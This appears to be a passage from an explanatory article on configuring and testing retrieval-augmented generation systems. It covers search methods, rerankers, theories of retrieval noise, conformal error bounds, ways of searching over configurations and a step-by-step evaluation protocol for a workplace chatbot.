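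The effect of MMR seems to depend even more on the model. MMR raised faithfulness by 5 and 6 points for the two models with the lowest scores and lowered it by 1 to 4 points for the other three. Hart and Weeger suggest that smaller models benefit from more varied evidence, while stronger ones already do well with the most similar passages and the rest distract them. Size doesn't separate the two groups, though, because faithfulness rose for Qwen3-32B and fell for the smaller Qwen3.6-27B.

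Chance may explain much of this pattern. MMR improved the search score by 4 to 11 points across models, but the search runs before the model receives any input, so the model can't have affected that score. Hart and Weeger attribute such variation to differences in the questions between runs. If those differences can move a search score by 7 points, they could also produce faithfulness changes of −4 to +6.

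MMR's effect on search also varied between studies. It helped in every comparison here, but it hurt in the experiments by Levy and colleagues and lowered recall in Bal and Puhan's biomedical test. Hart and Weeger's chunks overlapped, so MMR may have helped by removing near-copies from the top results. In the other two collections, similar passages probably contained evidence that the model needed.

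The paper's published averages don't directly test whether the effects of the template and the search method add up. For GPT-4o-mini, adding the two separate effects to its average gives a predicted faithfulness of about 0.96 for the detailed template with ordinary search. Its best configuration scored 0.96, but the paper doesn't identify that configuration.

### Better ranking, but not always better answers

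Kim and Lee (2025), in *Where Does Legal AI Fail?*, measured how changes to the search affected the final answer. They used 1,039 questions that citizens had sent to South Korea's finance ministry, with officials' replies as the reference answers. They tested 12 configurations, each combining dense, sparse or hybrid search, a reranker with or without extra training on legal questions, and either GPT-4o or EXAONE-3.5, a Korean model. Both models are now old. GPT-4o also graded the answers, marking one correct only if its conclusion and reasoning both matched the official reply.

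The extra training improved the ranking for all three kinds of search, but not always the answers. Each cell gives the result before and after the training:

| Search | NDCG@20 | Correct answers, GPT-4o | Correct answers, EXAONE-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.216 to 0.229 | 12.5% to 13.8% | 11.6% to 11.3% |
| Hybrid | 0.214 to 0.225 | 12.7% to 13.2% | 11.9% to 14.2% |
| Sparse | 0.138 to 0.211 | 13.8% to 13.4% | 14.4% to 12.3% |

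Sparse search improved ranking by far the most, but both models then gave slightly fewer correct answers. These changes are small given the margin of error of about 2 points on each percentage, but they still show that a builder can't predict the effect on answers from the effect on ranking.

Kim and Lee make the stronger claim that finding more of the relevant laws can itself make answers worse, because the extra material overwhelms the model. Their evidence is a regression that predicts whether each answer is correct from NDCG@20 and recall@200, the share of all relevant laws that appear in the first 200 results. Better ranking (higher NDCG@20) generally went with better answers, most clearly for GPT-4o, where an increase of 0.1 raised the odds of a correct answer by about 18% in the best case. Higher recall went with fewer correct answers in most configurations, but the effect was statistically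 significant in only two of the 12.

Information overload is also an unlikely cause, because the model always received only the top 20 documents. If two questions have the same NDCG@20 but one has a higher recall@200, the additional laws probably ranked between 21st and 200th, so the model never received them. Questions that involve many laws may simply be harder to answer.

The more serious problem was that for 52% to 56% of the questions, the first 200 results contained none of the laws that the officials had cited. People described their situations in everyday words, while the statutes used legal terms. If the first search found the right law more often, a better reranker would have more chances to rank it highly, and the two improvements together could help more than the sum of their separate effects.

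## Why are configurations tested rather than derived, and how should they be tested?

A builder can't yet derive the best prompt, chunk size or top-k from theory. Theorists have explained why retrieved text can help or harm, but only for models far simpler than a real LLM. Conformal methods can put an upper limit on the error rate of a finished configuration, but they require test questions from the intended use.

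### Theories of when retrieval helps

Guo, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation as Noisy In-Context Learning*, treat retrieved text as a set of unreliable worked examples. In their setup, a model must predict a number from d inputs, and the true answer is a weighted sum of the inputs plus some noise. The prompt contains m ordinary examples and n retrieved ones. The retrieved examples resemble the question more closely, but their answers have noise of their own. When they are very close to the question, the expected squared error is at most a constant multiple of

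**σ² + dmσ²/(m + n)² + d²nσr²/(m + n)² + B[d/m + d²n²/(m + n)²]**

Here σ² is the noise in the ordinary examples, σr² is the noise in the retrieved ones, and B is the squared size of the true weights. The second and third terms eventually shrink as n grows, because the noise averages out. The last term rises towards a limit, because the model learned from varied examples and now receives many that are nearly alike. So adding retrieved examples beyond some optimal number makes the predictions worse.

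This fits the experiments in which accuracy peaked and then fell as the prompt grew, but it doesn't locate the peak. The best n is an unspecified constant times (dB + σ² − dσr²)/(dB). With d = 100, B = 1 and both σ² and σr² equal to 0.1, that ratio is 0.9, so the best n could be 3 or 30 depending on the constant. The proof also assumes normally distributed data and a single layer of simplified attention, the mechanism that lets an LLM relate words to each other. It doesn't model chunks, instructions or the option to abstain.

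Guo and colleagues' own experiments show that the effect of adding retrieved items on accuracy depends on the collection. They used two older models built for retrieval and added up to 40 items to the prompt. Accuracy rose and then fell when the items were question-answer pairs from a training set. With Wikipedia passages, it rose slowly and kept rising, probably because such a large collection still has relevant passages further down the ranking.

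Other theories have similar gaps. In *A Statistical Framework for Data-dependent Retrieval-Augmented Models*, Basu, Rawat and Zaheer (2024) derive error bounds for systems with a search component and a predictor. They also derive a method for training the two together, which most RAG builders never do. *In-Context Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) shows that one linear attention layer can use retrieved text to carry out a step of gradient descent, the standard training procedure, but does not claim that real LLMs do this internally.

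Xu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory for Token-Level Harmonization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, study whether retrieved text helps or harms each token that a model writes. They express the net effect as

**KL(R ‖ M) − KL(R ‖ M\*)**

KL measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. R is the distribution of words in the retrieved text, M is the distribution the model predicts from its training alone, and M\* is the distribution it predicts once it has identified the text's subject. The first term, the benefit, is large when the text contains information the model lacks, and the second, the harm, is large when the text conflicts with what the model learned in training.

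Neither term is easy to measure, so Xu and colleagues derive a shortcut. They run the model with and without the passages. Where the two versions disagree on the next token, they keep the prediction made with retrieval if it is closer to the passages than to the model's unaided prediction. With LLaMA-2-7B, this method raised accuracy on TriviaQA from 43.8% to 53.5% when every passage was a distractor, and from 81.9% to 85.7% when none was.

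The shortcut scored 58 to 82 at telling helpful from harmful retrieval across three old models and four datasets, where guessing scores 50 and a perfect score is 100. It needs access to the model's internal layers, which companies that host closed models rarely give. It also counts closeness to the passages in an answer's favor, so it would probably pass "12 weeks" from the 2023 leave policy. And it chooses between two tokens after the builder has fixed the prompt and the chunks.

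### Certified error rates

Conformal methods use labelled calibration questions to turn a measured error rate into a guaranteed upper limit. Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024), in *C-RAG*, apply them to RAG configurations. Let R be the error rate on N calibration questions and δ the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. The limit is the smaller of two values of b. One solves

**R·ln(R/b) + (1 − R)·ln((1 − R)/(1 − b)) = ln(1/δ)/N**

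The other is the true error rate at which the chance of seeing no more errors than were observed falls to δ/2.718. If the leave chatbot gets 10 of 100 calibration questions wrong, the limit at 90% confidence is about 17%. If it gets 100 of 1,000 wrong, the limit is about 12%.

C-RAG can also identify all the configurations whose error rate is below a chosen level, with a correction for testing many at once. Suppose a builder wants 90% confidence that the true error rate is at most 10%, and has 100 calibration questions. If the builder tests a single configuration, it passes with up to four errors. If the builder tests 20 and uses the simplest correction, which divides δ by 20, each configuration passes only if it makes at most one error.

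The guarantee holds only if the calibration questions come from the same distribution as the real ones. Kang and colleagues extend it to questions that differ by a known amount, but a builder seldom knows that amount, and the limit rises as the difference grows. Their experiments also measured word overlap with a reference text, not hallucination. When Llama-2-7B wrote several candidates, they counted only the best one, but a chatbot has no reference text for choosing the best.

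In C-RAG, Kang and colleagues find through analysis and experiments that retrieving more examples (a higher top-k) generally lowers the risk, while in their noisy-example theory, Guo and colleagues find a point beyond which more examples raise it. Each result depends on assumptions about how useful the later examples are, so a builder would have to measure their usefulness.

A related approach filters answers instead of certifying a configuration. Software splits an answer into claims, scores each one and removes those below a cutoff. To set the cutoff, it finds the lowest value that would remove every false claim from each calibration answer, then takes a high quantile of those values. With a 90% target, at least 90% of filtered answers should contain no false claims.

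Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that high factuality targets often left answers empty or useless, and an empty answer counts as fully factual. The guarantee also failed when the questions changed or when distractors appeared. These problems arose even without search failures, because the models were given enough reference material for every question. Small models that check whether a text supports a claim did at least as well as LLM scorers while using less than a hundredth of the computation.

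With a small calibration set, the cutoff can depend on a single answer. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses 30 calibration questions in its 60-question experiments and targets of up to 95%. At 95%, the usual formula sets the cutoff at the 30th of the 30 values (31 × 0.95, rounded up), which is the highest. One calibration answer with a high-scoring false claim would therefore set the cutoff for every user, and a 97% target would need more than 30 questions. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that its method must be recalibrated when the questions change and that the method's premise doesn't hold when retrieval fails.

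### What the theories leave out

None of these theories has a variable for wording. A builder can write σr² for the noise in retrieved examples, but can't write anything similar for the difference between "use only the passages" and "base your answer on the passages". Some paraphrases of the confidence-threshold instruction worked and others didn't, and nobody could have predicted which.

The best configuration also depends on the document collection, since the chunk size that worked best for technical support questions worked worst for short factual ones. Changes also interact, which makes a good configuration harder to derive. In the study by Levy and colleagues, three search improvements together delivered much less than the sum of their separate gains.

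A well-tested choice can stop being the best when the model changes. In tests by Hart and Weeger, the detailed template helped one model a great deal and another hardly at all. An application that switches from the first model to the second may lose the benefit even though its prompt stays the same. Similarly, a workaround for an old model's fault may only add overhead with a new one.

### When defaults may be enough

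Some findings transfer to other collections. Reranking improved search in most studies that tested it, and explicit end dates on old rules should help with any collection whose documents change. On three further benchmarks with 100,000 to 200,000 documents, Levy and colleagues' lighter pipelines also had similar measured quality to the heavier ones and were 10 to 20 times faster.

Tuning also takes time and money. Levy and colleagues spent about $5,200 and 310 hours on their experiments, which is a lot for a chatbot that answers questions about one handbook. A team with 50 test questions can't detect most differences between chunk sizes, so its choice of settings would mainly reflect chance.

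A good starting point is a strong model, chunks that follow the document's sections, a reranker, and a prompt that restricts the model to the retrieved passages and lets it decline to answer. The builder still needs to test this default once on real questions, because a setup that works on Wikipedia may fail on a handbook full of cross-references. If the measured error rate is acceptable, the builder can stop there.

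### Ways to search for a better configuration

| Method | How it chooses what to test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full grid | Every combination | Cost multiplies with each added setting |
| One stage at a time | Finds the best value of one setting, keeps it and moves on | Can miss settings that work only together |
| Random search | Draws combinations at random | Learns nothing from earlier results |
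| Bayesian search | Predicts which untested combinations will score well | Has little to learn from in a short search |
| Prompt optimizer | Rewrites instructions or swaps few-shot examples | Can fit the prompt to the test questions |

The most useful comparison comes from IBM. Orbach, Eytan and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Hyper-Parameter Optimization Methods for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, ran a full grid of 162 configurations, so they knew what a cheaper search would miss. The grid had three chunk sizes, two overlaps, three embedding models, three values of top-k and three answering models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They chose configurations on development questions and scored the winners on separate test questions. These are the worst and best development scores for answer correctness, according to a GPT-4o-mini judge:

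| Collection | Development questions | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning papers | 41 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| Biomedical passages | 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Wikipedia, mostly short answers | 663 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Wikipedia, long answers | 1,000 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| IBM product documentation | 45 | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Testing about 10 configurations matched a full grid search on all five collections and improved on an arbitrary starting configuration by up to 20%. Random search did about as well as TPE, a Bayesian method. Tuning one setting at a time, starting with the answering model, worked best. The more common practice of tuning in pipeline order took longer to find a good configuration and required building a new index at almost every early step.

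The answering model had the largest effect on correctness, which helps explain why random search worked. With three models to choose from, the chance that 10 random draws all miss the best one is about (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7%. Random search would do worse if success depended on one rare combination of many settings.

"Matching the grid" is also a loose standard for the two smallest collections because they had only 30 test questions each. The study used fixed prompts for each model and no reranker, so its results can't be used to rank prompting and reranking against the choices it tested.

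The best model depended on how answers were scored. Llama was in the best configuration for every collection when the judge scored the answers, but Granite or Mistral won when the score was word recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appeared in the reply. Word recall does not penalize extra text, so a builder who optimizes for it may select a model that adds unsupported claims.

Orbach and colleagues also tried a cheaper test, with a tenth of the questions and a much smaller collection. On the biomedical passages, this made almost no difference. On the long-answer Wikipedia set, which shrank from 178,890 passages to about 1,000, random search and TPE chose worse configurations. The smaller collection may have left out the distractors that a good configuration has to handle. Levy and colleagues also saw rankings change with collection size.

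*Beyond Grid Search* (Afzal, Zheng and Matthes, 2026) compared seven Bayesian strategies on three datasets and cut search time by up to 84% relative to a full grid, with comparable accuracy. This doesn't show that Bayesian search beats random search, since Orbach and colleagues' random search skipped 94% of their grid. Bayesian search should have a larger advantage when there are many settings to tune and a budget of hundreds of tests.

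Researchers have tried other strategies. *CDS4RAG* (2026) alternates between tuning the search settings and the generation settings. *RAGSmith* (2025) uses a genetic algorithm, which recombines and alters the best configurations found so far. It evaluates about 100 configurations per run.

Hart and Weeger prefer a full grid because it shows how the settings interact, while a Bayesian search mainly finds the best configuration. Zheng, in a thesis on Bayesian search, objects that a grid gives no insight into the settings. Hart and Weeger are right about a completed grid, but they ran only part of their own 192-configuration grid. A small grid of two or three promising changes is a reasonable compromise.

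Prompt optimizers automate the wording of prompts. DSPy, an open-source framework, adjusts instructions and few-shot examples within a pipeline the builder has already set up. GEPA, an optimizer that works with DSPy, has a language model read records of failed attempts and propose new instructions. GEPA then keeps several candidates that do well on different questions and continues to revise them.

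An optimizer improves whatever the score rewards. If "I could not find it" scores no better than a wrong answer, the optimizer may drop the prompt sentence that permits abstention. If the score rewards faithfulness alone, the optimizer may produce a prompt that makes the model copy true but irrelevant sentences. The penalty scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose for benchmarks avoids both problems.

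### Choosing the best of 20

Testing many configurations creates a problem of its own. Suppose a builder tests 20 configurations on 100 questions each, and all of them truly have an error rate of 10%. The standard error of each measured rate is 3 points. The lowest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors below the mean, so the winner's apparent error rate is about

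**10% − 1.87 × 3% ≈ 4.4%**

The builder would think tuning had removed more than half of the errors, when it had removed none. The normal distribution is an approximation here, and an exact calculation gives 4.8%. With 100 candidates, which a prompt optimizer can easily generate, the exact calculation gives 3.3%.

If every configuration answers the same 100 questions, the scores tend to rise and fall together, which reduces the winner's false advantage but doesn't eliminate it. *The Price of Choosing Examples* (2026), a theoretical paper on choosing what goes into a prompt, warns that reusing validation questions can leak information into the choice even when every retrieved item is relevant.

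The remedy is to test the winner on new questions that weren't used to choose it. Its expected error rate on those is 10% again. But each new set works only once, because a builder who sees a disappointing result, edits the prompt and reruns the same questions has turned them into a development set.

### A testing protocol

For the leave chatbot, a practical procedure might look like this:

1. **Collect and divide the questions.** Take 900 real questions from employees, including some that the handbook can't answer. Use 300 for development and lock away 600 for the final comparison. Keep different wordings of the same question in the same group, so that tuning on one wording can't inflate the final score.

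2. **Label each failure by its cause.** At an error rate of 14%, the development set yields 42 wrong answers. Suppose 12 had sufficient context and 30 did not. Someone then searches the handbook by hand for those 30 and finds the answer for 18. Better search can help with those 18, while the other 12 call for abstention or a new document. If an outdated policy caused a wrong answer, label it separately, since the remedy is to fix the collection.

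3. **Change the largest term first.** Here that is (1 − s)·h0, the errors made without sufficient context. A clearer abstention instruction is the cheapest change to try because it needs no new index, followed by section-based chunks or a reranker. If the choice of answering model is still open, compare models before tuning anything else, then revisit the prompt for the chosen one.

4. **Test the finalists together.** If a new prompt and a new search method each helped, run all four combinations of old and new on the development questions. Then run the best combination and the current system on the 600 locked questions, and have a person check the answers on which they disagree.

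5. **Report errors with abstentions and cost.** Suppose the current system is a fixed pipeline and the challenger is an agent:

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline | 84 | 4 | 12 | $5 |
| Agent | 90 | 7 | 3 | $18 |

The agent gives six more right answers and three more wrong ones. Even ignoring cost, it is better only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than twice the benefit of a right one.

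6. **Retest after every change of model.** Keep about 200 development questions as a regression set and rerun them when the answering model, its host, the embedding model or the document collection changes. Count the questions that got worse and those that got better. If an update breaks 12 answers and fixes 3, chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about 3.5% of the time, so the builder should keep the old version while looking for the cause.
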